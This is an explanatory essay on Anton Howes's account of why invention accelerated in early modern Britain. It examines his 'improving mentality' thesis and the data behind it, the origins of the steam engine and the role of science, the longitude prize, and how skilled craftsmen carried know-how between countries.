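# Anton Howes on science, tinkering and tacit knowledge in the history of invention

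## Who is Anton Howes, and what does he think makes an inventor?

Anton Howes is a historian of invention who mainly studies why invention accelerated in Britain between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. This acceleration led to the Industrial Revolution and sustained economic growth. He completed a PhD on the subject at King's College London in 2016, worked at Brown University, and then returned to King's as a lecturer in economic history. His first book, *Arts and Minds* (2020), is a history of the Royal Society of Arts, a subscription-funded body that has promoted improvements of all kinds since 1754, and he became the society's official historian. He also writes the newsletter Age of Invention, where he tries out material for a book on the causes of the Industrial Revolution. Some biographies still call him head of innovation research at The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank he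 joined in 2020, but the think tank's own page, *Anton Howes*, now lists him as a former head. He may also have left his Royal Society of Arts post, since his profile on the site Superpeer mentions it in the past tense, though the page of his literary agent, Rebecca Carter, gives it as current.

Historians have attributed the Industrial Revolution to coal, empire, secure property rights, high demand and many other causes. Howes sides with those who think ideas mattered most, especially Joel Mokyr, the Northwestern University economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

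### What Howes takes from Mokyr

On the day of the prize, Howes published an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, *What makes Joel Mokyr great* (2025), in which he credits Mokyr with turning him towards the history of invention. Much of the essay concerns the distinction between propositional knowledge, which is knowledge of how nature behaves, and prescriptive knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something. In Howes's example, a scientist knows from observation that air has weight, and a craftsman knows from long experience how to make a long glass tube. Making a barometer takes both kinds of knowledge.

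The physics shows why both halves matter. Fill a tube with mercury, close one end and stand it upside down in a dish of mercury, and the column sinks until its weight balances the air pressing on the dish, at a height of roughly 76 centimetres. In a shorter tube the mercury simply stays at the top, and nobody learns anything. So the instrument needs a glassworker who can make a tube about a metre long that does not leak or crack, and it needs someone with a reason to want one. (The example tidies up the history a little, since experiments with such tubes in the 1640s were themselves part of how people became convinced that air presses on things.)

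Some of what the glassworker knows could be written in a manual. The rest is tacit knowledge, which a person gains through practice and cannot fully put into words or drawings. Howes told the investor and podcaster Ben Yeoh in *Anton Howes on innovation history, the improving mindset, and progress studies* (2021) that acquiring it used to require years of copying someone else, usually as an apprentice. He thinks video has begun to break down this barrier, so that a remote apprenticeship could be nearly as good as one in person.

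According to Howes, economists should learn from Mokyr that how a society organises its knowledge matters more than how much it knows. A country with excellent natural philosophers and glassworkers may still get no barometers if the two groups never meet. Eighteenth-century Britain had societies, publications and correspondence that brought them together.

Howes also discusses Mokyr's division of inventions into two kinds. Micro-inventions are smaller improvements that economic conditions can explain, as when a market grows, work divides into specialised tasks, and productivity rises. Macro-inventions are breakthroughs that nobody would have expected from changes in prices or resources, such as the Montgolfier brothers' hot air balloon of the 1780s. "Macro" refers to novelty, not impact, and many macro-inventions needed much more work before they mattered to anyone. Howes ultimately traces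 macro-inventions to advances in people's understanding of the world.

Howes is less comfortable with the division than the essay suggests. In an earlier conversation for Brown Political Review's *BPR Interviews*, he rejected the contrast between great inventors and tinkerers, who improve things by making, trying and altering them. He said that every famous leap consists of smaller improvements, and that "they're really all tinkerers." His favourite invention also fits neither of Mokyr's explanations.

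### The improving mentality

That invention is John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733. A weaver makes cloth by passing a shuttle of thread from hand to hand across the loom, under some threads and over others. Kay put a wooden box at each side to catch the shuttle and attached a string with a handle, so that the weaver could jerk the shuttle across quickly. As Howes points out in *Is innovation in human nature*, this took some wood and string. It needed no science. There was no new incentive for it either, because wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages and a faster loom would have been profitable at any time. Kay did badly out of it, as competitors pirated his patent and angry weavers drove him to France.

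When the materials, knowledge and motive for an invention had been available for centuries, Howes argues, nobody had made it because it had not occurred to anyone to look. He thinks innovation is something people receive from others, not part of human nature. What they receive is a habit of looking for things to improve, which he calls the improving mentality. In the abstract of his working paper *The Spread of Improvement* (2017), as reproduced on the site Upcarta, he describes it as "a frame of mind" and expressly denies that it was a technique, a skill or a special understanding. It starts with dissatisfaction, as he told Yeoh, and unlike the creativity of a child tinkering at random, it is directed at fixing a particular fault that the improver has noticed.

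Howes does not deny that incentives matter, but he argues that a person who has never had the idea of improving a loom cannot weigh the costs and benefits of doing so. In a comment under the same essay, he says that one of the hardest things he tries to do in seminars is persuade economists that innovation may lie outside a person's set of choices altogether. He gives the example of a conference where name tags kept flipping over to their blank side. Out of hundreds of people, all of whom wanted to be recognised, only one wrote their name on the back as well.

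This explains how a person becomes an inventor, but not why Britain had so many. Other places, among them Song dynasty China and the Dutch Republic, had seen bursts of invention that ended. In *How Innovation Accelerated in Britain 1651-1851*, a blog post he wrote shortly after finishing his PhD, Howes adds that British inventors encouraged others to invent, much as believers spread a religion by making converts. They published, lectured, founded societies, advised strangers and seldom kept secrets. Only about 40 per cent of them held patents, and few of those ever sued. James Watt, who guarded his steam-engine patents fiercely, was unusual.

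### The inventors he counted

Howes bases all this on a collection of biographies. He started from the Great Exhibition of 1851, went back two centuries, and gathered what he could find on the activities and experiences of 677 innovators. They include gardeners, surgeons and an advertising pioneer as well as engineers, because he counts any improvement to any practice and uses "invention" and "innovation" more or less interchangeably. By March 2017, when he appeared on the podcast Economics Detective (2017), the collection had grown to more than 1,000 people, began in 1551 and recorded their education, experience and relationships with one another. A few years later, the investor Matt Clifford put it at over 1,500 in *TiB 153*. Clifford describes all 1,500 as part of the PhD, which cannot be right if the thesis covered 677.

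The most often repeated figure is Clifford's report that over 80 per cent of the inventors had prior contact with another inventor. The argument about contagion depends on this figure, but it comes second-hand from a podcast conversation. Howes's own summary of the thesis gives no percentage for prior contact and says only that "nearly all" began to innovate after meeting inventors. The summary uses "over 80%" for the share who tried to spread innovation to others. *Innovators working together* (2016), by Stephen van Dulken, a former inventions specialist at the British Library, likewise takes from Howes's paper that at least 83 per cent of the 677 shared their innovations. The figures for contact and sharing may both be correct, since they measure different things in samples of different sizes.

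Taken at face value, it also leaves up to a fifth of inventors with no known predecessor. The records may be thin, or some people may come up with the idea of improvement by themselves, as somebody at the start of the chain must have done. Howes thinks the mentality reached Britain from Italy and the Low Countries, but that doesn't explain how the first person to have it got it.

According to Economics Detective, a "large fraction" of innovators worked in industries outside their expertise. On his blog, Howes mentions a carpenter who transformed clockmaking, a lawyer who developed artillery and an art dealer who sold his collection to lay the first underwater telegraph line. He left readers to guess their names, but John Harrison, William Armstrong and John Watkins Brett fit the descriptions. He told Yeoh that neither formal education nor a background in the trade is necessary, though either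 can help, and that ignorance sometimes helps too. Experienced ironmakers told Henry Bessemer that his idea for making steel was impossible. Bessemer, who had been inventing in other fields for decades, tried it anyway and later said he had "nothing to unlearn." Howes added that not everyone will be a Bessemer, and that some people who set out to reinvent a field may find that the experts were right.

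An outsider's invention could still depend on skills the outsider lacked. Mokyr (2017), in *Bottom-up or top-down?*, attributes the great inventions of the period to pathbreaking ideas combined with the dexterity of trained artisans. In a British Academy lecture, Mokyr credits apprenticeship with producing the engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights who put other people's designs into practice. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, note that contemporaries attributed Britain's success largely to its plentiful artisans, especially in metalworking. Howes can accept all of this, because his data are about who starts to invent, while Mokyr and his colleagues write mostly about who gets inventions to work. Howes himself says that inventors "rely on other experts" for what they cannot do.

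### Does contact mean contagion?

Suppose that 80 per cent of inventors really had met an inventor beforehand. Whether that is impressive depends on what share of similar people had also met an inventor but never invented anything, which the dataset can't show because it contains only inventors. Among the inventors, the odds of contact are 4 to 1. If half of the comparable non-inventors had such contact, their odds are 1 to 1, and contact goes with a fourfold rise in the odds of becoming an inventor. If only a tenth had it, the rise is thirty-six-fold. If 80 per cent had it too, contact made no difference.

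The true share could well be high, because Howes counts teachers, colleagues, employers, employees, neighbours, friends, family and acquaintances, and treats anyone who improved anything as an inventor. A literate instrument-maker in London in 1780 would very likely have known at least one inventor by that definition.

Howes does have a loose comparison group in the weavers who came before Kay. He writes that these millions never knew another innovator and so never received the idea. But he can only assert this, because nobody recorded whom medieval weavers knew. They also differed from Kay in many other ways, including what they could read. A fairer test would follow apprentices in one trade and one town, some with inventive masters and some with masters who weren't, and count how many of each went on to invent.

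The records are also uneven. Biographers like to mention connections to famous people, and they write more about people who became famous themselves, so they are more likely to record an inventor's acquaintances than a glover's. This would inflate the share of inventors with contact, and it would also make a simple comparison with non-inventors misleading, because their friendships were recorded less often. But the records could also understate the share, because an obscure inventor may have had an important workmate whom nobody recorded.

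A harder problem is that inventors may have sought one another out. Howes looks for contact that came before the first invention, which rules out people who became inventors and then made inventor friends. It does not rule out a curious young man who joins a scientific society because he already likes machines, meets inventors there and patents something five years later. Clustering does not settle the question either. Clifford relays Howes's observation that some tiny villages saw an extraordinary outbreak of invention in the eighteenth century. Inventiveness spreading from person to person would produce that pattern, but so could a new mill or a rich patron. The better cases are the ones where the future inventor had little say in the contact. Joseph Bramah probably did not take his job as a young cabinet-maker to be near inventors, but he watched his employers improve toilets and went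 on to invent locks and a hydraulic press.

Even where the contact did cause the inventing, it may have passed on useful knowledge rather than a mentality. Dowey (2017), in *Mind over matter*, argues that scientific societies, mechanics' institutes, public libraries and masonic lodges made such knowledge easier to get. Howes treats some of these same bodies as places for preaching that mentality. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, build Dowey's idea into a model of economic growth and use patents from Britain and France to estimate how hard it was to get knowledge in each country and each technology. Their study covers a second country, which Howes's does not, but patents would miss about three in five of the people in his original sample.

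Howes's best reply to this rival explanation is that inventors so often changed fields. The physician Erasmus Darwin improved carriages, and his friend Richard Lovell Edgeworth, under his influence, went on to work on agricultural machinery and telegraphs. If Darwin had passed on only information about carriages, one would expect Edgeworth to have improved only carriages. This is evidence for a general habit of mind, but its strength depends on how common such cases were, and Howes himself says that many innovators stuck to what they knew, with potters influencing potters and engineers influencing engineers. Some knowledge is also useful in more than one field, such as how to cut metal accurately or whom to ask for money.

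Howes has conceded a good deal on his larger claim about Britain. He writes in his blog summary that he cannot explain why Britain was unique by looking at Britain alone, and that he would need to study inventors in societies where invention failed to accelerate. He has since moved the start of the story back to the 1540s and 1550s and given institutions a large part in it. In an interview on the Works in Progress podcast, he describes a small circle of mint officials and merchants who, during a currency crisis, set up joint-stock companies, brought in skilled foreigners and encouraged the use of patents. This gave London a class of investors willing to back new techniques. His interviewer, Ben Southwood, who had accepted Howes's theory for ten years, was puzzled and asked whether it was now about institutions and no longer about everyone catching the habit of innovating. Howes answered that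 the two are connected, because projectors who needed many investors had to print some of their secrets to attract them, and the printed secrets prompted more invention. But this means that a young Londoner who met an inventor in 1600 was also meeting the inventor's backers and reading the inventor's pamphlets, and we cannot tell from a biography that records the meeting which of these led the Londoner to invent.

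## Did inventors need science first? The case of the steam engine

The steam engine is the standard example of an invention that science made possible. In the first engines to enter wide use, steam did only part of the lifting, or none. Steam filled a vessel, cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed something into the near-vacuum this left. So it seems that nobody could have designed such an engine before discovering atmospheric pressure.

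Howes told this story several times before doubting it in a three-part newsletter series in 2022. In his account, the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli concluded from experiments with mercury in 1644 that we live at the bottom of an ocean of air. Around 1650 Otto von Guericke built a pump that could empty a vessel of air, and by 1672 he had used the atmosphere's pressure on a piston to lift 1,200 kilograms. Robert Boyle, Robert Hooke, Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin looked for faster ways to make a vacuum under a piston. One method was to explode gunpowder there, but residue built up after a few strokes. Papin then noticed that steam leaves a partial vacuum when it cools, and he published his experiments in English in 1687. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger in Devon, may have read them. By 1712 he had an engine working near Dudley Castle.

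Newcomen hung a piston from one end of a rocking beam and the rods of a mine pump from the other. The weight of the rods held the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. Cold water condensed the steam, the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and the beam hauled up the rods with a load of water.

Thomas Savery, who patented his engine in 1698, doesn't fit this sequence well. His engine had no piston. Steam filled a closed vessel, cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed mine water up a pipe into the vessel. Fresh steam then drove the water out through a second, higher pipe. A second vessel went through the same steps, alternating with the first. According to Howes, Papin had to consult Savery about how he had got condensation to work in an engine.

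### What the theory adds

Air pressure pushes water up a pipe only until the weight of the water balances it, as with the mercury in a barometer. The greatest height is therefore the air pressure divided by the product of the water's density and the strength of gravity. With ordinary values, that is 101,325 / (1,000 × 9.81), or about 10.3 metres, and a better pump cannot raise this limit. Savery's imperfect vacuum raised water less than 9 metres in practice, so in a deep mine the boiler would have had to stand far underground. Steam then had to push the water up from the vessel, and every further 10.3 metres needed another atmosphere of pressure, which was a high pressure for the boilers and pipes of the 1690s.

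Newcomen's piston avoids the limit. The cylinder of the 1712 engine is usually given as 21 inches (0.533 metres) across, so the piston's area is 0.223 square metres. With a perfect vacuum below the piston, the atmosphere pushes it down with a force of 22.6 kilonewtons, the weight of about 2.3 tonnes. The rods carry this force to a pump at the bottom of the mine, which lifts the water from there and needs hardly any suction. If the beam has equal arms and there is no friction, the greatest depth is 10.3 metres multiplied by the square of the cylinder's diameter divided by the pump's. A pump 7 inches across is a third as wide as the cylinder, so the engine could in principle raise water nine times 10.3 metres, or about 93 metres. Someone who knows the pressure of the air can therefore work out how large a cylinder a mine needs before paying for one.

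The builder still has most of the work to do. If the water left in the cylinder is at 80°C, its vapour pushes back on the piston with nearly half an atmosphere of pressure, and the force drops to about 12 kilonewtons. Cooling the cylinder further strengthens the stroke, but the next charge of steam then has to reheat the metal, which burns more coal. The piston must also slide without leaking.

Newcomen seems to have discovered his most important improvement through a leak. At first he condensed the steam by cooling the outside of the cylinder, which was slow. Then, according to an account quoted in The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*, he was surprised to see the engine "go several strokes, and very quick together," and found a hole in the piston that was letting cold water in. (In Howes's version, some solder melted.) Newcomen then injected cold water into the cylinder deliberately.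 Knowing that air has weight would have helped him see why a faster vacuum was useful, but would not have led him to put the water inside.

### Devices older than the theory

Howes's *The origins of the steam engine*, an illustrated essay published by the history of technology site The Roots of Progress, traces both of Savery's effects back to an experiment that Philo of Byzantium described in the third century BC. Philo heated air trapped in a sealed container, and the expanding air pushed water up a tube into an open vessel. When the air cooled, the water came back.

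Hero of Alexandria put this to use in the first century. In his fountain, the sun warmed a container and the air inside pushed water out of a spout. At night the container refilled itself from a reservoir below. He also described temple doors that opened when a priest lit a fire on the altar. Air heated inside the altar pushed water into a hanging bucket, and the bucket's added weight pulled a rope that opened the doors. When the fire went out, the cooling air drew the water back and a counterweight shut the doors.

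Other devices used the push of steam alone. Alchemists boiled water in an aeolipile, a vessel with a narrow spout, to get something like a blowtorch. By 1606 the Spanish military engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz had an engine for mines. Water ran into a vessel by gravity, and steam from a boiler forced it up a pipe. A second vessel filled while the first emptied. This is the upper half of Savery's engine, without the condensation.

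A machine in a 1615 book by Salomon de Caus, a French engineer at the English court, surprised Howes. Four copper vessels, partly filled with water, stood in the sun. As they warmed, the air inside expanded and pushed the water through a pipe to a fountain. At night the air cooled and contracted, and water rose from a cistern below, past a valve that stopped it from running back. De Caus added lenses to concentrate the sunlight. He also gave a recipe for a cement that would hold glass to hot copper, and Howes takes this oddly specific detail as a strong sign that de Caus had built at least one of the machines.

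We would say that the atmosphere refilled the vessels. De Caus said that they drew up water to avoid being empty, because he believed, like most people then, that nature does not permit a vacuum. In a garden fountain the two explanations predict the same thing. They predict different things only when water has to rise more than 10.3 metres. The discovery that is supposed to have made the steam engine possible began when engineers ran into this difference. In 1630 Giovanni Battista Baliani wrote to Galileo about a large copper siphon that would not work. Galileo replied that a column of water is like a rope, which snaps under its own weight if it is too long, and that the gap above it must be a vacuum. Gasparo Berti tested this in 1643 with a lead pipe more than 34 feet high and a glass top, and Torricelli repeated the experiment in miniature with mercury.

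Howes concludes that people exploited atmospheric pressure long before they understood it. He accepts that Torricelli, Papin and the rest may have inspired one another and then Newcomen, but he no longer thinks this chain of influence was necessary. He suggests that Savery's engine alone could eventually have led somebody to a machine like Newcomen's.

Some people may have understood air pressure earlier than this chronology suggests. Bigotti's *The Weight of the Air* reports that Santorio Santorio, a professor of medicine at Padua, was already attributing vacuum phenomena to air pressure in 1612, three years before de Caus's book. Bigotti argues that this insight allowed Santorio to build the first sealed thermometers. Howes describes Santorio's thermometer as an open instrument, disturbed by changes in air pressure, and credits the sealed version to the Grand Duke of Tuscany in the 1640s.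 If Bigotti is right, at least one inventor was developing theory and device together by 1612, although this doesn't show that de Caus had heard of Santorio's work.

The suggestion that Savery's engine could have led to Newcomen's is harder to judge. Howes points out in another newsletter post, *Sweet on Savery*, that Savery knew about pistons and thought their friction was a serious problem, which may be why he avoided them. Someone starting from Savery's engine would have had to overcome the same objection. We also cannot tell how much science Savery relied on, because almost nothing is known about his training. But he was working half a century after Torricelli, and his 1702 prospectus contains some theory, including the remark that falling water has a force equal to the force that raises it.

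### When does a device become an engine?

Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, raised a different objection in the comments on the first part of the series. He suspected that a machine has to cross some threshold of force before it is useful to industry, and cited an estimate that Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque (turning force) than Hero's aeolipile. He compared a machine below that threshold to a very slow computer, which is technically a computer but no use to anyone. He also thought that Newcomen's engine mattered because it produced motion, which can drive sawmills and locomotives as well as pumps. Crawford thinks that if heat engines needed a later design change to become powerful, cheap to run and widely applicable, that change deserves to be called the key invention.

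Howes replied that the torque estimate applies only to the spinning ball with nozzles, which is the best-known version of the aeolipile but not the common one. It may have been meant to demonstrate something about the origin of the wind, so comparing it with Watt's engine makes little sense. He added that Newcomen's engine was a pump, like Savery's, and that steam power became general only later, with Watt. The two pumps should be compared by how much water they raised for the fuel, space and building cost they required. Savery's was much cheaper to build. He called it "the miner's friend," but it was probably never used to drain mines. It supplied water to houses and gardens, and raised water to turn factory waterwheels, through much of the eighteenth century.

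This defends Savery well, but de Caus less so. In the series Howes calls de Caus's machine a solar-powered steam engine, whereas the essay attributes its action to trapped air. The difference matters for Crawford's threshold. If sealed air cools from 60°C to 20°C, its pressure falls by about 12 per cent, which can raise water by 1.2 metres at most. Condensing vapour would add to this. A vessel containing only steam loses about 96 per cent of its pressure when it cools to 30°C, enough to raise water nearly 10 metres. Somebody had to drive the air out with steam first to get from the fountain to the engine.

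The earliest full description of this step in Howes's essay is from 1653, nine years after Torricelli's experiment, when the French Jesuit Jean François published a device for supplying kitchens with water. Steam filled a raised vessel and pushed the air out through a vent. When the user closed the vent, the steam condensed and water rose from below. The gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff had tried something similar at Vauxhall in the late 1630s, which would put it before Torricelli, but nobody has yet found the full details. Howes's conclusion is therefore secure for devices that used air but only probable for those that used steam.

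Crawford also asked whether Howes meant that the engine did not need science. Howes replied that he was "not at all arguing" that science was unimportant, since the Latin *scientia* just means knowledge. He was asking which knowledge was needed, and in particular whether using atmospheric pressure on an industrial scale depended on the discoveries of Torricelli, von Guericke, Huygens, Boyle and Papin.

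### Why nobody did it sooner

If the principle was available in antiquity, something else must explain the wait. Howes argues in the third part, *Why wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?* (2022), that people rarely try to improve things, so "low-hanging fruit can be left on the tree for decades or even centuries." He makes the same argument about Kay's flying shuttle.

This explanation fits the delay before the sixteenth century better than the delay after 1600. Howes's essay describes few people doing anything new with these effects between Hero and the sixteenth century, but quite a number after 1600. De Ayanz built his mine engine, the Dutch scientist Isaac Beeckman sketched something very like Savery's engine in 1622 with air in place of steam, and Kalthoff, the English writer William Petty and the Marquess of Worcester all worked on raising water by heat. That may still be few people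 for a continent, but Kalthoff and Petty did pursue the idea. They wanted to pump out mines and found that suction stopped working at about 10 metres. They needed either stronger boilers or a piston, so a pump for a deep mine was not an especially easy invention.

### Between the scholar and the workshop

Kelly and Ó Gráda (2020), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, think both sides of the dispute tend to assume, mistakenly, that science belonged to one group of people and tinkering to another. Sceptics such as the economic historian Robert Allen stress that most major inventors had little to do with Enlightenment learning, while Mokyr looks for the lectures and societies through which it reached them. Kelly and Ó Gráda point instead to the mathematical practitioners, who taught applied mathematics, wrote textbooks in everyday language and made instruments, often doing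 all three. Their customers were navigators, gunners and surveyors.

Logarithms show how quickly these people could turn theory into a tool. Within months of John Napier's idea, Henry Briggs of Gresham College in London had produced usable tables. His colleague Edmund Gunter then marked logarithms on a ruler, so navigators could calculate by measuring off lengths with a pair of dividers. The Royal Navy used Gunter's rule until the 1840s.

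The practitioners' main legacy for industry was a supply of people who could make accurate things out of metal. In the eighteenth century, England had a third of France's population but at least three times as many instrument makers. Kelly and Ó Gráda argue that these craftsmen, along with watchmakers, had the skills to build Watt's engine, with its elaborate valve gear, and Arkwright's spinning frame, with its trains of gears and rollers. In work with Mokyr, they found that the supply of mechanically skilled craftsmen in the late eighteenth century explains much of the variation in industrial employment across 41 English counties in 1831. Counties with more of these craftsmen may have had other advantages too. The evidence is also mostly about building complicated machines after 1760, so it doesn't show what Savery and Newcomen needed to know.

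In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, the economist Julius Koschnick (2026) has tried to measure how much theory and practice helped each other in general. Koschnick uses 285,985 titles from a catalogue of works printed in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, and adds short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. Title pages of the period averaged about 55 words, so they can stand in for abstracts. About 6,300 of the titles count as propositional knowledge, in fields such as physics, astronomy and chemistry, and about 4,800 as prescriptive, in fields such as navigation, instruments and the trades.

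A language model trained largely on early modern English converts each title into a list of numbers, so titles with similar meanings get similar lists. Koschnick scores a title as innovative if it resembles what its field published over the next twenty years more than what the field had published before. A title has received a "spillover" if it is closer to recent work of the other kind than similar earlier titles in its own field were. Koschnick then tests whether, among titles from the same field and year, those with larger spillovers were also more innovative.

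Before 1720, practical titles that drew more on theory were less innovative. The relationship turned positive around 1740. By 1760–79, a doubling of the spillover measure was associated with 10.6 per cent more innovation in practical titles, and with 8.3 per cent more in theoretical titles that drew on practice. For patents the figure was 9.4 per cent. To check whether converging writing styles explained the result, Koschnick repeated the test with spillovers from all 44 other subjects in the catalogue. None had as large an effect in 1760–79.

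These are associations, and Koschnick does not present them as the causal effect of reading a particular book. The measures are also noisy. Between 1720 and 1799, a patent's innovation score has a correlation of only 0.02 with how often the patent was later cited. Inventions kept secret are missing.

Koschnick suggests that some of the early harm may be explained by bad theory, such as the belief that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. De Caus could believe this and still build a fountain, but an engineer who relied on it in a mine would have had problems. Savery's patent and Newcomen's first engine both date from the years when drawing on theory did not yet help on average. This fits Howes's doubts about the standard account, although an average over thousands of titles is weak evidence about two inventors.

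The results for later patents vary by industry. Theory was associated with more innovation in industries including engines, mining, metallurgy, glass and pottery. In textiles, the industry of Kay's shuttle, Koschnick finds no significant effect and suggests that tinkering may have mattered more. Across all practical titles, the link between theory and innovation was strongest where the language was close to that of precise measurement, the instrument makers' speciality.

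## Why was a sound idea not enough? Trials, skill and the movement of skilled people

By 1714 European mathematicians knew several ways to find a ship's longitude, its east–west position, but sailors could not rely on any of them during a long voyage. In 1707 a British fleet had misjudged its course home and struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly, and about 2,000 men had died. In *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), an essay for Works in Progress, Howes retells the search for longitude mainly to correct people who cite it in favour of prizes. It is also his clearest example of the gap between having a sound idea and implementing it, which means making it reliable and affordable.

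The main methods of finding longitude were already old. A sailor could compare local time with a clock that kept the time at home, measure the Moon's position among the stars, or use a map of how far compass needles stray from true north in different places. Isaac Newton called the known methods "true in the theory, but difficult to execute." The mathematicians William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton proposed a new method, in which ships anchored at fixed longitudes would let off fireworks at set times and a passing sailor would work out his distance from the delay between flash and bang. They lobbied Parliament for a reward, and Parliament decided to pay for accuracy, whatever the method.

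### What a clock had to do

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so one degree of longitude equals four minutes of time. If a clock set to London time reads three in the afternoon when the sun is at its highest over the ship, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. Under the 1714 Act, a method accurate to one degree would earn £10,000, and one accurate to half a degree would earn £20,000, after a test on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. Half a degree is two minutes of time and the voyage took about six weeks, so to earn the larger prize a clock could drift by no more than about 2.9 seconds a day.

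A navigator could correct for a clock that lost exactly ten seconds every day, but a clock whose rate changed was a problem. The steel spring that controls a watch gets weaker as it warms, and an uncorrected watch loses roughly 11 seconds a day for every extra degree Celsius. A lasting change of a quarter of a degree would use up the whole allowed error, and a ship bound for Jamaica sails into a much warmer climate. The clock also had to keep time despite the rolling of the ship and oil that thickened as it aged.

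John Harrison dealt with the heat by fixing a strip of brass to a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel, so the pair bends as it warms, and Harrison used the bending to shorten the working part of the spring. This required no new physics, but Harrison still took almost thirty years and four designs to make a timekeeper that was good enough. On the official voyage to Barbados in 1764, it was wrong by about 39 seconds, an error of less than ten nautical miles in the ship's position.

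Astronomers also succeeded in finding longitude at sea, so Howes objects to the popular story in which a humble craftsman beat them. The Moon moves past the stars at about half a degree an hour, so a sailor with a table of its future positions can use it as a clock. But the Earth turns about 27 times faster than the Moon moves, so any error in the Moon's position becomes an error about 27 times as large in longitude. To find longitude to within half a degree, a sailor needs the combined error of the table and the measurement to be no more than about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width.

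Newton's theory of the Moon could not predict its position accurately enough for sailors to find their longitude. Tobias Mayer's tables, which reached Britain in 1755, came close. Mayer took the form of the equations from the theory of gravity and then adjusted the numbers until they fitted observations, so the theoretical solution also involved a good deal of trial and error. It depended on instrument makers too, because a sailor had to measure a tiny angle from a moving deck. The first instrument suited to this, the reflecting octant, dates only from 1731.

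Nevil Maskelyne, the astronomer whom the popular story casts as Harrison's enemy, tested the lunar method on a voyage to St Helena. He then persuaded the authorities to pay people to calculate the Moon's positions in advance and publish them in *The Nautical Almanac*. Howes calls this solution cheaper than Harrison's, better tested and "unfailingly reliable". "Unfailingly" is too strong, because sailors cannot use the Moon under cloud or for a few days around each new moon. But Maskelyne had good reasons to want more data on Harrison's watch, which was expensive and the only one made so far.

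### Grants or prizes?

Howes argues that the £20,000 longitude reward itself did little. The Board of Longitude, the committee that judged the prize, did not formally meet for 23 years, during which its members individually rejected over a hundred poor proposals. It first met to give Harrison some money from a much smaller budget for developing promising ideas, and it went on funding him for three decades. Mayer's tables arrived 41 years after the Act that created the prize. He was born nine years after the Act, and he sent his results to the Admiralty, not the Board, and only because friends kept urging him to. Spain, France and the Dutch Republic had offered longitude prizes before. Howes thinks the British one worked because it also funded development. The obstacle named in the Act itself was "want of money for trials and experiments".

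The long waits show that a huge prize didn't bring a quick answer, but not that it had no effect, because we have no case of the Board giving the same grants without a prize. Howes admits that too little is known about Harrison's early life to say what drew him to the problem, though Harrison seems to have been working on clocks for more than a decade before he approached the Board. By the usual count, he received about £4,300 in grants and £18,750 in rewards, and he was still fighting for the last of the rewards at eighty, so the prize was probably on his mind. But he could not have paid for brass and workmen in 1740 with a reward that came in 1765, so Howes is right that the grants were essential.

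Howes concludes from this that prizes suit problems where people know roughly what to do and need to refine it, as in the modern contest to predict the shapes of proteins. He also points out that to "discover" the longitude meant to disclose a method as well as to find one. In 1765 the Board made Harrison take his watch apart in front of a panel and explain each piece. It then paid one of the panel, the watchmaker Larcum Kendall, £450 to make a copy. Although Kendall was one of the best watchmakers in London and had drawings, Harrison's explanation and the original watch in front of him, he did not finish until 1769.

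### Hiring people who knew how

Two centuries earlier, the English government needed to get copper out of its silver coins, and almost nobody in the country knew how. Howes described the episode to Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center in *Anton Howes on Trade, Innovation, and the Forgotten History of Salt*. To pay for Henry VIII's wars, the mint had been replacing silver in the coinage with copper, and the money supply roughly tripled in nine years. Prices rose, and people blamed merchants, landlords and one another. The small circle of mint officials and merchants who later set up joint-stock companies understood that the coins were the cause, but they did not know how to remove the copper either.

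One way to restore the coinage is to add silver. Suppose a kilogram of coin is half silver and half copper, and the mint wants it to be nine-tenths silver. The half-kilogram of copper must become a tenth of the total, so the mint has to add four kilograms of silver to make five. England did not have that much, partly because people were hoarding good silver or sending it abroad. The other way is to take the copper out, and the government hired Germans, mainly from Augsburg and Nuremberg, to do this. With their help it replaced the coinage in 1560 and 1561, which people counted among Elizabeth I's greatest achievements.

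The standard German process for such metal was liquation. The refiner melted the metal with lead and cast it into cakes, then heated the cakes until the lead ran out but the copper stayed solid. Silver dissolves readily in molten lead, so most of it left with the lead. The refiner then heated the lead in a blast of air until it turned to oxide and could be drawn off, leaving the silver behind. If the cakes were too cool, the lead stayed in them, and if they were too hot, the copper slumped into the lead. With no thermometer, the refiner had to judge the heat by eye.

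Howes says that the Germans kept their technique secret, but that it would have been very hard to carry out on a large scale even without the secrecy. The second point is stronger, because Georgius Agricola's book on mining, *De re metallica*, had described liquation at length in 1556, before the recoinage, with pictures of the furnaces. Anyone in London who read Latin could have looked it up, but the government still hired Germans.

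Howes describes many of the early patents that the same circle encouraged as contracts for bringing other industries to England. A foreigner, or a foreigner's English backer, received the sole right to practise a trade there. In return, the holder promised to bring in a certain amount of investment and a certain number of skilled workers, and to train a certain number of English people before the patent ran out. In 1624 Parliament limited patents to fourteen years, a term historians usually explain as the length of two apprenticeships. Howes does not say how many English workers learned the trades under these contracts, and a master whose income depends on a rare skill has little reason to teach it quickly.

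By the 1710s the traffic was going the other way. Howes told the Works in Progress podcast that Sweden, Russia, Spain and France were all sending industrial spies to Britain, who tried to get into workshops and to tempt workers abroad. Parliament responded by forbidding skilled artisans such as watchmakers, instrument makers and metalworkers to leave the country. It evidently thought that the knowledge would leave with them. (Later in the century it banned the export of some machines too, so it must have thought that a machine could also give away a good deal.)

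### Apprentices and books

Historians of craft knowledge mostly agree with those legislators. The economic historian S. R. Epstein argued in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) that guilds lasted so long because they made it worthwhile for masters to train apprentices. An apprentice is a burden at first and is tempted to leave as soon as he becomes useful, but guilds could bar those who left early from the trade. Skills then spread to other towns when trained workers moved there to find work or to escape war and persecution.

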